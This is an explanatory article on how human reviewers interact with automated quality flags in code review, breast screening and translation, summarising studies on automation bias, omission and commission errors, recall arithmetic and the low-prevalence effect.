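# Human reviewers and automated quality flags: missed errors and misleading agreement

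## What does a human reviewer add to an automated check?

An automated quality flag is a mark that a software tool places on all or part of an item to warn a reviewer that something may be wrong. The most familiar example is the line under a misspelt word. Far more consequential work is now checked in the same way, with a tool marking the material first and a person then confirming, correcting or adding to the marks. How well that person serves as a second check depends on what they read and what they already know of the tool's verdict while reading.

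Before a change to a program joins the main code, the programmer's colleagues normally read it through. AI tools now do this too, and attach comments to particular lines, for instance to warn that the program never checks some input. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined whether developers changed their code after receiving such comments. The study covered more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools in 178 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Results varied widely, and short comments that included a snippet of code were more likely to lead to changes. A study of this design can show what happens to lines that carry a comment, but it doesn't cover bugs on the other lines.

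On a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, the flag is a box or similar mark that software places around a spot that might be cancer. The US regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), defines the software as intended to "direct attention to portions of an image" that may reveal an abnormality. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) stress that the radiologist still has to decide whether the spot looks like cancer and whether to call the woman back for tests.

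In translation, the flag is a highlighted phrase. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, some with highlights and some without. The highlights came from three sources. One was a model trained on errors that people had annotated. Another was the translation model's uncertainty, which the researchers estimated by running the model ten times with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much the probability it gave each word varied. The third was the edits of three earlier translators, with text highlighted if at least two of them had changed it. So a highlight can mean that a phrase resembles known errors, that the model was uncertain about it, or that other translators edited it. An unhighlighted phrase has only passed whichever test produced the highlights.

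### Four ways to combine person and tool

The arrangement that takes the least human time sends reviewers only the flagged items. Meta does something close to this with code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system, RADAR, that scores each proposed change for risk, runs automatic checks and a language-model review, approves the safer changes without a person, and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. Meta uses it because the number of changes per developer per month rose 51% in a year, mostly due to AI agents. RADAR's approval rate is about 60%, and Meta later reverses the changes it approves a third as often as others. That is somewhat reassuring, but RADAR picks the safer changes to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show what a human reviewer would have caught in them.

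Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a breast screening study in which radiologists read only about a third of the exams because the AI had rated the rest low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose 15%, and the rate at which women came back for tests rose nearly as much. Any cancer in the unread two-thirds would have to be found through symptoms or at a later screening.

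Alternatively, the person sees everything, with the flags visible from the start. In medical imaging, the FDA calls this concurrent reading, where the radiologist can view the software's marks at any time while interpreting the image. Translators who work with highlights also see the flags from the start, as do developers who open a change that already has a tool's comments.

Real systems often combine human review with automated checks. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million exams, including the Swedish MASAI trial. In that trial, radiologists read every exam, but the AI scored each one from 1 to 10, and the score determined how much human attention it got. Exams that scored 1 to 7 went to one radiologist, who did not see the AI's marks. Exams that scored 8 or 9 also went to one radiologist, who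 did see the marks, and exams that scored 10 went to two radiologists, with the marks included.

A person can also review first and see the automated flags afterwards. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed such a system in Germany. If a radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with a suggested location, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Among 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the software, this alert, called the "safety net", appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

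The software's second feature worked in the opposite order, tagging 59% of the exams in this group as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist before anyone had read them. Readers still sent 8,032 of the tagged exams to a conference for discussion with colleagues, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. In many exams, one of the two readers worked without the software, so people who never saw the tag may have caught some of these cancers. Twenty is small beside 204, but the screening round would have missed all 20 if people had read only the exams the tool had not cleared.

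Even reviewers who see the flags only after making their own assessment can still drop a correct finding when they notice that the tool did not mark it. Under the breast-screening procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a reader who had already decided to call a woman back was not allowed to reverse that decision after looking at the software's marks.

In a blind review, a person checks every item without seeing the tool's output, so the tool can't influence their verdicts. Someone compares the two sets of verdicts later. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that worked this way. Radiologists read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual and found 106 cancers. The AI's opinion was then revealed only for the 1,345 exams where it recommended calling the woman back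 and the radiologists had not. Reviewers looked at those exams again, called back 55 women and found 11 more cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study also kept its radiologists blind to the AI, and sent exams above a set risk score to a conference even when no radiologist had picked them out. The drawback of blind review is the labour of having a person read every item and then settling the disagreements.

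### Omission and commission errors

Aviation was the first field to run into problems with people monitoring alongside automated checks. In the 1990s, as cockpit computers were taking over the job of detecting malfunctions, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study how this affected the people who were still supposed to be watching. With colleagues, they described the problem in airline-style cockpit crews as automation bias, a term other fields have since borrowed. It is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. They called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

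A reviewer who relies on an automated check can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. A commission error is accepting a wrong flag, label or score from the tool. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows the difference. Students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced each event that needed a response. It failed to announce six events out of 100, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid made both kinds of error, although they knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. They could have avoided both by checking those instruments.

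The word "because" in the definition of an omission error means that a miss counts only if the tool contributed to it. People also miss things when they have no tool, so Skitka needed to compare the students who had the aid with the other half, who faced the same six events without it.

The same two errors occur outside aviation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so the tools are still worth using. Alberdi and colleagues connect commission errors with acting on a false warning, and omission errors with taking the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. In both cases, people rely on the flag or its absence instead of checking for themselves.

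### A batch of 1,000 items

Suppose a batch holds 1,000 items, such as scans, sentences or changes to a program, and 100 of them contain an error. The tool flags 100 items, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. It misses the other 30 errors, which are among the 900 unflagged items.

| | Contains an error | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 870 | 900 |
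| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all real errors that a reviewer or tool finds. Here the tool finds 70 of 100 errors, so its recall is 70%. In medicine, recall is also called sensitivity, though breast-screening services also use "recall" to mean calling a woman back. Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, which here is also 70 of 100. The two figures match only because the batch contains as many flags as errors. A tool that flagged 200 items and caught 80 of the errors would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%.

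Both measures need a reference standard, a set of verdicts treated as correct. This is manageable for precision, since someone can check how many of the 100 flags are right. Recall is much harder to measure because its denominator includes errors that the tool and everyone else may have missed. De Vries and colleagues could not yet calculate the true sensitivity of either their radiologists or their AI because they lacked the three years of follow-up needed to see which women developed cancer between screenings.

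Sarti and colleagues evaluated the highlights by comparing them with the translators' own edits. When translators into Italian worked with highlights from the trained model, they changed 28% of the highlighted text (precision), and 22% of the text they changed was highlighted (recall). But an edit may reflect taste rather than an error, and these translators could see the highlights as they worked, so their edits were not an independent test of the highlights.

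Suppose a person reviews the batch of 1,000 but checks only the flagged items. A perfect reviewer would remove all 30 wrong flags and keep all 70 right ones, raising precision from 70% to 100%. Recall would stay at 70%, because the other 30 errors are in items the reviewer never opened. A more ordinary reviewer might keep 65 of the right flags and 5 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 flags kept, 65 would be right, so precision would be 93%, and recall would fall to 65%.

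This does not depend on the particular numbers. Write *r* for the tool's recall and *c* for the share of its correct flags that the person confirms. The recall of the two together is

*r* × *c*

and since *c* cannot exceed 1, the result cannot exceed *r*. Precision improves whenever the person accepts a larger share of the right flags than of the wrong ones, which is not a demanding standard. So a reviewer confined to the flags can make the tool's output cleaner, and can lose some of what it found, but can't add to it.

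Removing false alarms is useful, since 30 of them may mean 30 frightened patients, or 30 pieces of good code that someone rewrites for no reason. To find more errors, though, the reviewer has to check the 900 unflagged items. A reviewer who read all of them and found 20 of the 30 errors would raise the combined recall from 70% to 90%, provided the reviewer also kept all the correct flags. The work would be dull, because only one in 30 unflagged items contains an error, compared with seven in ten flagged items.

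In three of the four arrangements, a person is given those 900 items to review. But reviewers who can see the flags may not check the unflagged items properly, and their rate of agreement with the tool may not show this, because someone who passed all 900 items unread would agree with the tool on every one.

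## Do reviewers miss the errors a tool leaves unflagged?

To test whether flags make reviewers miss more unflagged errors, researchers must know where the errors are and have people look for the same errors with and without the tool, as Skitka did with the simulated aircraft. Few studies do both. The closest are in code review, breast screening and translation, and their results disagree.

### Code review

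In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs of 75 to 528 lines. All but one of the developers were professionals, and their median programming experience was ten years. The researchers had planted one to seven problems in each program. Some were bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Most were weaknesses such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match what the program did.

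The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions, with the same mix of programs in each. In the first condition, developers started from scratch, as in ordinary code review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT Plus, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted problem. The researchers had written that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that a tool had generated it.

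The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers reported a median of 50%, whether they started from those reviews or worked alone. Those who had the complete review usually reported everything in it.

Now suppose that the developers had reviewed the code alone and someone had then added whatever GPT-4 found. A developer misses half the problems and GPT-4 misses 58%. If the two miss problems independently of each other, together they find

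1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

or about 71%. The developers who saw the GPT-4 review fell some 20 points short of that. They did no worse than people without a tool, so what they lost was a potential gain.

The 71% figure assumes that GPT-4 and the developers find problems independently, which is generous because problems that are hard for people are often hard for models too. If GPT-4 had found only problems that the developers would have found anyway, the two together would have found 50%, and there would have been no gain to lose. The true figure is probably between 50% and 71%.

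Other figures from the experiment suggest that the developers did search less on their own. If they kept every planted problem GPT-4 had found, they caught only about one in seven of those it had missed (8 of the 58 percentage points), whereas developers working alone found half of all the planted problems. The problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder, but that is a steep drop. Counting all the issues in the final reviews, planted or not, developers working alone reported an average of 7.7. Those with a GPT-4 review reported 11.8, of which 7.1 came from GPT-4 and 4.7 were their own. The fall from 7.7 to 4.7 overstates the loss, because some of the 7.7 would have duplicated GPT-4's comments. The issues GPT-4 added beyond the planted problems were also fairly minor. Two outside developers gave them an average severity of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

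Across their 24 reviews, developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code, while those with GPT-4 reviews commented on 371. Individual reviews did not clearly differ in how many lines they covered, but developers who started from the same GPT-4 review tended to comment on the same lines, which made their total smaller. Teams assign a second reviewer to notice things the first did not, so this overlap makes the second reviewer less useful even if each reviewer is as good as before.

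The developers showed no visible sign of trading thoroughness for speed. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for reviews from scratch, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers also rated their confidence similarly, at 3.7 out of 5 with the GPT-4 review and 3.5 without it.

These results come from 24 reviews per condition, and Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may lack statistical power. Their regression model estimates that the GPT-4 review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted problem. But the standard error they report gives a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double, so the data fit either a moderate loss or a moderate gain. They also cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find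 certain kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

GPT-4 is also several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), which tests AI agents on finding bugs, still supports its warning about over-trust with one controlled study of expert developers, whose results match the experiment's. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025). Ten developers at WirelessCar each reviewed two real code changes, one with an AI summary and comments at the start and one with an assistant that answered only when asked. The researchers designed the second version partly because of the finding that highlighted lines can draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the code. Developers generally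 preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study did not measure how many bugs they missed with either version.

Newer tools presumably leave fewer problems unflagged than GPT-4 did, but users still report missed problems. In a developer survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

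Relying on flags does less harm when the tool is better. Suppose a tool finds 80% of the problems and the reviewer still finds only one in seven of the rest. Together they find 83%, compared with the 50% that the reviewer would find alone. If the reviewer had worked independently of the flags, the combined total would have been 90%, so relying on them lowers the total by 7 points instead of 21. However, the reviewer adds only about 3 points to what the tool finds, and any problem the tool misses will most likely get through.

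### Breast screening

Radiologists used marking software long before current AI systems. One product, the R2 ImageChecker, placed about two marks on each woman's mammograms and marked around 90% of cancers in early evaluations. According to its labelling, using it as directed did not increase the potential for missed cancers.

In a British trial, 50 readers, most of them radiologists, examined 180 cases with and without the software. The trial found no significant difference, on average, in how many cancers they caught. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty contained cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these according to the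 methods section, or half according to the abstract. In some of the missed cases it had marked nothing, and in others only the wrong place. The researchers kept the set similar to the earlier ones in other respects so that readers would not notice that the software was performing much worse.

Twenty readers from the original trial went through the set with the software's marks. They were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the marks. On average they called back only 52% of the women with cancer, and they did particularly badly on cancers that the software had not marked. This surprised the researchers, who had not planned a comparison group. Because the cases might simply have been very hard, they gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. These readers caught significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest where the software had failed.

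Unlike in the code experiment, people with the tool did worse than people without it. The comparison is weak, though, because the researchers could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers who saw the software's marks were radiologists, against six of the 19 who did not. If radiologists are the better readers, that imbalance would have hidden some of the harm, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The result also applies more to a tool that suddenly starts to fail than to ordinary screening, because these readers had become used to software that marked roughly seven cancers in ten and then, without warning, met cases where it missed most of them.

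The original trial avoids the problem of mismatched groups, since every reader saw every case with and without the software's marks. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Using the readings made without the software, they graded each cancer by how many readers missed it, and each reader by the share of cancers they called back minus the share of healthy women they called back. With the marks, the 44 lower-graded readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six highest-graded readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest.

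That gain is less than one extra cancer for each of the 44 readers, while the loss is about two for each of the six. In total, that makes roughly 32 extra correct decisions and 13 lost ones, so a tool can look harmless or mildly useful on average even when some readers miss cancers they would otherwise have caught. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the loss, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data and six readers is a small group (the 95% interval for their loss runs from 3 to 26 points). Still, their earlier analysis had found that the software failed to mark most of the difficult cancers, so the loss appears where reliance on flags would produce it. Alberdi and colleagues, reviewing this work in 2009, note that the effect could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the software, so complacency can't be the whole explanation.

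In the United States, Fenton and colleagues linked the use of the older software in routine screening to more false alarms among healthy women in 2007. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without the software across many screening centres and found no improvement with it, as Patterson and Kunar (2024) recount in *The message matters*. These findings did much to lower early hopes for such software, but they don't show that it caused radiologists to miss unmarked cancers. The lack of improvement on average could mean that the software helped radiologists find marked cancers but made them miss unmarked ones. It could equally mean that radiologists had learned to ignore marks that were nearly always false.

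Laboratory experiments can separate these possibilities, though their participants are usually not radiologists. In earlier experiments that Patterson and Kunar review, people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software at all. Bright marks on the image might cause this by capturing attention automatically, so Patterson and Kunar replaced them with a text message beside the image. Their 152 participants each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained an artificially inserted cancer, and the software flagged 20 of the 30. Participants still relied too heavily on the software. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present") and appeared only with suspicious images than when messages also appeared with images the software classified as clear.

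Modern AI flags mammograms far more selectively, but it still misses some cancers. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI reading mammograms without human help. In the largest Norwegian data set, of 122,969 exams, the AI found 745 cancers and missed 212, or 22% of the total, at a fairly strict threshold. About one in 520 unflagged exams contained a cancer, compared with the one in 30 in the batch of 1,000 items.

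The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that AI can help radiologists despite this. Radiologists in the trial found more cancers with AI support than under standard reading by two radiologists, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The second result matters because a cancer that the AI scored low and the radiologist then missed would often surface between screenings. If radiologists did rely too much on the AI, its benefits outweighed the harm.

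However, MASAI did not measure how many cancers radiologists missed because they relied on the AI. It compared two whole screening procedures with different numbers of readers, not the same radiologist's performance on unflagged cancers with and without AI. Radiologists also did not see the AI's marks on lower-scored exams, which limited how far the marks could mislead them. A hospital that showed marks on every exam might get a different result.

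### Translation

The best evidence against the idea that people overlook unflagged errors comes from translation. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) describes a method intended to make judging translation systems cheaper. Normally, annotators mark the errors in each translated segment, which is about a sentence long, and then score it from 0 to 100. In the new method, called ESA-AI, a GPT-4-based tool named GEMBA marks errors first, and the annotator deletes, changes or adds marks before scoring. Professional translators tried this on translations from English into German.

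To check whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers corrupted some translations and made sure the tool did not flag the damage. Annotators who saw AI flags on the rest of the text marked 71% of these planted errors, compared with 56% for annotators without AI. On this measure, flags elsewhere in the text made people better at catching unflagged errors.

Annotators marked the nonsense more often with AI, but their scores showed the opposite pattern. They scored the corrupted translation below the intact one 86% of the time without AI and 76% of the time with it. Many of the unaided annotators who did not mark the nonsense had probably noticed it and lowered the score instead. Those with AI were already editing a set of marks, which may just have made them readier to add another. Segments had an average of 1.63 marks after annotation with AI and 0.45 without.

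The planted errors were also very easy to spot. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in "squirrels are never". The test therefore shows whether annotators read the text at all, but it is weak evidence of whether they would catch a subtle mistranslation. The annotators with AI each had fewer segments, so they may have been less tired.

Some evidence suggests that the reviewers stayed alert. They made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning, which counts against the idea that they gradually came to accept whatever the tool marked. The share of the AI's marks they accepted also fell from 84% just before a corrupted segment to 73% just after it. But this means the planted errors were reminding them that the tool could fail, and reviewers in ordinary work rarely get such an obvious reminder.

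Zouhar and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with each other much more closely when they had AI assistance. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two people rank the translations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.376 without AI to 0.533 with it for scores that annotators gave directly, and from 0.327 to 0.671 for scores calculated from their error marks. The researchers attribute the rise in calculated scores to both annotators starting from the same marks. They see the rise in direct scores as a sign of better annotation. This has some support, since the AI-assisted scores also matched a separate expert evaluation better than the unaided ones did. But shared marks can make two people's scores more similar whether or not the marks are right. Both GEMBA and the assisted annotators ranked a GPT-4 translation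 system first, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that a tool built on GPT-4 may favour GPT-4's own translations.

Their claim about the tool's recall is harder to accept. GEMBA left 24% of the segments unmarked, and annotators added no errors to 88% of these. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tool catches nearly everything. Yet annotators who trusted the tool and skimmed the unmarked segments would have produced the same figure. If *e* is the share of unmarked segments that really contain an error, and *d* is the share of those in which the annotator finds one, then the share with an added mark is

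*e* × *d* = 0.12

If annotators found errors in 71% of the faulty segments, the rate at which they caught the planted nonsense, about 17% of the unmarked segments contained an error. If they found only 30%, because real errors are subtler, the figure is 40%. The data fit both estimates. Zouhar and colleagues suggest skipping the unmarked segments, which would save almost a quarter of the budget and barely change the ranking of the translation systems. That may be reasonable for ranking systems, but nobody would find the errors in those segments.

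*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators who regularly annotate errors with two automatic tools, one of them GEMBA, on news texts from the same collection of translations. Starting from scratch, the translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the tools did. If all of those marks were right, the tools' average recall could not have been above 37%. Annotators do disagree about what counts as an error, and when they revised a colleague's marks they deleted 21% to 25% of them. Discounting a quarter of the human marks still gives a ceiling of about 50%. This is an average over both tools, so GEMBA alone may have done better, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of nearly complete recall.

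More encouragingly, when Riley and colleagues showed annotators a tool's marks in the same study, the annotators looked beyond them and added roughly two new marks for every one the tool had made. Nobody had told them whether the marks came from a person or a machine, so they had no special reason to trust the marks. Starting from the tool's marks also brought their results closer to the study's reference standard, the results of annotators who had revised human work.

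Even so, the total number of errors marked hardly changed. Counting the marks they kept, changed and added, annotators who started from a tool's output finished with about 2.5 times the tool's count for Chinese to English and 2.8 times for English to German, compared with 2.7 times when annotators started from scratch. By contrast, annotators who reviewed their own earlier work added 30% to 41% more marks, so there were still plenty of errors to find.

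## Why does attention follow the flags?

A reviewer can miss an unflagged error by never looking at it, by looking without taking it in, or by noticing it and deciding it is acceptable. The finished review looks the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, researchers record where people look and for how long. They also count false alarms, because people who have become more reluctant to call anything an error will raise fewer false alarms as well as miss more errors.

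### Complacency

The usual explanation is that people come to trust a tool and stop checking it, which psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias, which other researchers had treated as a separate problem, and explained both through attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People attend to whatever seems to need them most, and a tool that rarely fails seems to need little watching. If this is right, reviewers with nothing else to do should miss few more errors with flags than without them.

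The evidence for the attention account is mixed. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had three tasks, including quality control. Those who could see a reliable partner's quality ratings checked much less themselves. When Cymek gave people a single task, searching images for a letter, seeing a partner's marks made no clear difference compared with working alone. Both results fit the account. But if attention had simply moved to the task for which they alone were responsible, participants in the chemical plant should have put the effort they saved into that task, and they did not.

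People can also miss more defects even when they have only one task. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry until a participant moved a small window over them with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much each person uncovered and for how long. Some participants worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80.

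Participants who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each picture, took about the same time, and said they had tried equally hard. The researchers suggest that people with the robot kept looking over the pictures but took in less of what they saw. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few students and only five defects, but the result shows that time spent on an item is a poor guide to how well someone has checked it.

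### Stopping early

Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality in an image makes them less likely to find a second, an effect they call satisfaction of search. Flags could make this worse by giving reviewers the first finding immediately. Reviewers would then look at less of the item, so the additional errors they miss would be mostly in flagged items.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers as they searched for a target in visual noise. When software marked places where the target might be, observers did better overall, but they looked at less of the image and missed more of the unmarked targets than without the software. In a second experiment, where the marks told observers what an object was, they again looked at less of the image but did not miss significantly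 more unmarked targets.

AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports eye-tracking results showing that software drew readers of colon CT scans to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on the scans. The developers in Tufano's study did not work any faster with GPT-4's comments either. Total time can mislead, though, because a reviewer may spend many minutes on the flags and very few on everything else.

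Satisfaction of search also can't explain misses in unflagged items, such as the 900 in the batch, because the tool has pointed out nothing in them that could satisfy the reviewer.

### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, with or without a tool. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this in the laboratory. Its participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

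Errors are rarer among the items a tool leaves unflagged. In the batch of 1,000, one item in ten contains an error, but only one in 30 of the unflagged items does. A reviewer checking the unflagged items is therefore searching for rare targets, even if they don't trust the tool.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare had no reliable effect on how well people could tell them from other things, but it made people demand much more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts. An experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* shows the same pattern. When targets fell from 50% of images to 10%, the share of targets that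 people found dropped from 58% to 40%, and false alarms dropped from 2% to 0.4%.

People may also give up sooner when targets are rare, but this can't fully explain why they miss a larger share of them. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found the same effect when people monitored a constantly changing display, where the search has no point at which to quit.

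Radiologists in real breast screening also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

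How often people miss a kind of target seems to depend on how rare that particular kind is. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A tool that catches all the common kinds of error may therefore leave its reviewer with the kinds that people are worst at finding.

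Rarity could also explain the circuit-board result. The robot's human partners had checked 240 pictures with no unmarked defects before the robot first missed one, while people working alone had been finding defects all along. Counting false alarms might have shown whether the robot's partners had become inattentive or just more reluctant to add a mark, but Cymek and colleagues counted only the defects people found.

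### Anchoring on the tool's account

A translator who would have scored a sentence 60 out of 100 may score it 75 after seeing that a tool gave it 80, even if they read it closely. This is anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a value seen beforehand. In a code review, the reviewer may anchor on both the tool's report that a function fails to check its input and the implication that nothing else is wrong with the function. Anchoring should therefore cause reviewers to miss errors in flagged items as well as unflagged ones, however hard they look.

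Few experiments isolate why attention follows the flags. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass on a mammogram when it lay outside the software's mark, but a shortened search would have the same result. Patterson and Kunar's work with text messages is more informative, because a message beside the image can't draw the eye to a particular spot. If a tool comments only on suspicious images, no message already means "clear". Adding messages about clear images therefore gave people no new information, yet they missed more cancers with them. A stated verdict may influence people more than an implied one, although the wording of the messages also mattered.

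### Shared responsibility

People often put less effort into a task they share than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Reviewers might treat a tool as a colleague and put in less effort for the same reason. If sharing the job is enough to cause this, people should try less hard as soon as they know that someone else is checking, even if they never see the other's verdicts.

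Cymek found no sign that either partner slackened when pairs searched the same images without seeing each other's marks. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. Some of the gap may be because first inspectors tried harder, knowing a colleague would see their work.

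The students who worked with the robot also felt just as responsible for the task as those who worked alone. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek reviews, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. Theories of loafing allow for this, since a good partner makes one's own effort seem unnecessary. But people would also behave this way if they were judging whether another look was worth the effort.

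### How careful reviewers can miss more

Alberdi and colleagues object to attributing all such misses to complacency, partly because the term implies that the reviewer is at fault when the tool may be. They describe several other possible causes, including false flags. Radiologists want to know why the software marked each spot, and working that out takes time and attention away from the rest of the image. They may also dismiss a correct mark if it appears among several obviously false ones. A reader can then do worse with the tool even on a cancer it marked, as happened in Alberdi and colleagues' breast-screening data, and trusting the tool too much can't explain that result.

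The software can also change a radiologist's decision without changing where they look. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow that would normally be just enough reason to call the woman back. They check the software's marks, find none on the shadow, and don't call her back. This makes some sense, because a screening service can handle only so many call-backs, and if the software prompts extra ones, readers have to be stricter about the rest. With the software, a stricter reader may catch more cancers overall but still miss a few they would have caught alone.

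False alarms in Cymek's second experiment fit this account. People who saw a partner's marks raised an average of 0.4 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, though they inspected almost as much of each image (87% versus 89%). They seem to have become more reluctant to add marks of their own. This did little visible harm, since once the partner's marks stopped, they found about as many targets as people working alone.

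Even readers who mistrusted the software relied on it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest they did so because they had little other information to guide them when a cancer was hard to detect.

### When is an unflagged item worth checking?

Some reliance on flags is reasonable. Most unflagged items are sound, and a reviewer who learns this from experience has learned something true. Alberdi and colleagues call the result "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of making decisions. A reviewer should inspect an unflagged item only if

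*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the item contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer finds the error if it is there, *L* is the cost of letting it through, and *c* is the cost of looking.

In the batch of 1,000, *p* is 30 in 900, or 3.3%. Suppose a careful reviewer finds two-thirds of these errors and spends two minutes on each item. The reviewer then finds an average of one error per 45 items, or one every 90 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if catching an error is worth more than 90 minutes of the reviewer's time, which is clearly true for a missed cancer but probably not for a clumsy phrase in an internal memo.

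Suppose a better tool finds 90 of the 100 errors and still raises 30 false flags. That leaves 10 errors among 880 unflagged items.

| | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Looks per error found | Reviewer's time per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool finds 70 errors | 3.3% | 2 in 3 | 45 | 1.5 hours |
| Tool finds 90 errors | 1.1% | 2 in 3 | 132 | 4.4 hours |
| Tool finds 90, and the rest are harder to see | 1.1% | 1 in 3 | 264 | 8.8 hours |

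The last row may be the most realistic, because the errors that a good tool misses are often subtle and people get worse at finding errors as they become rarer. So the number of errors a reviewer finds by looking can fall faster than the number present.

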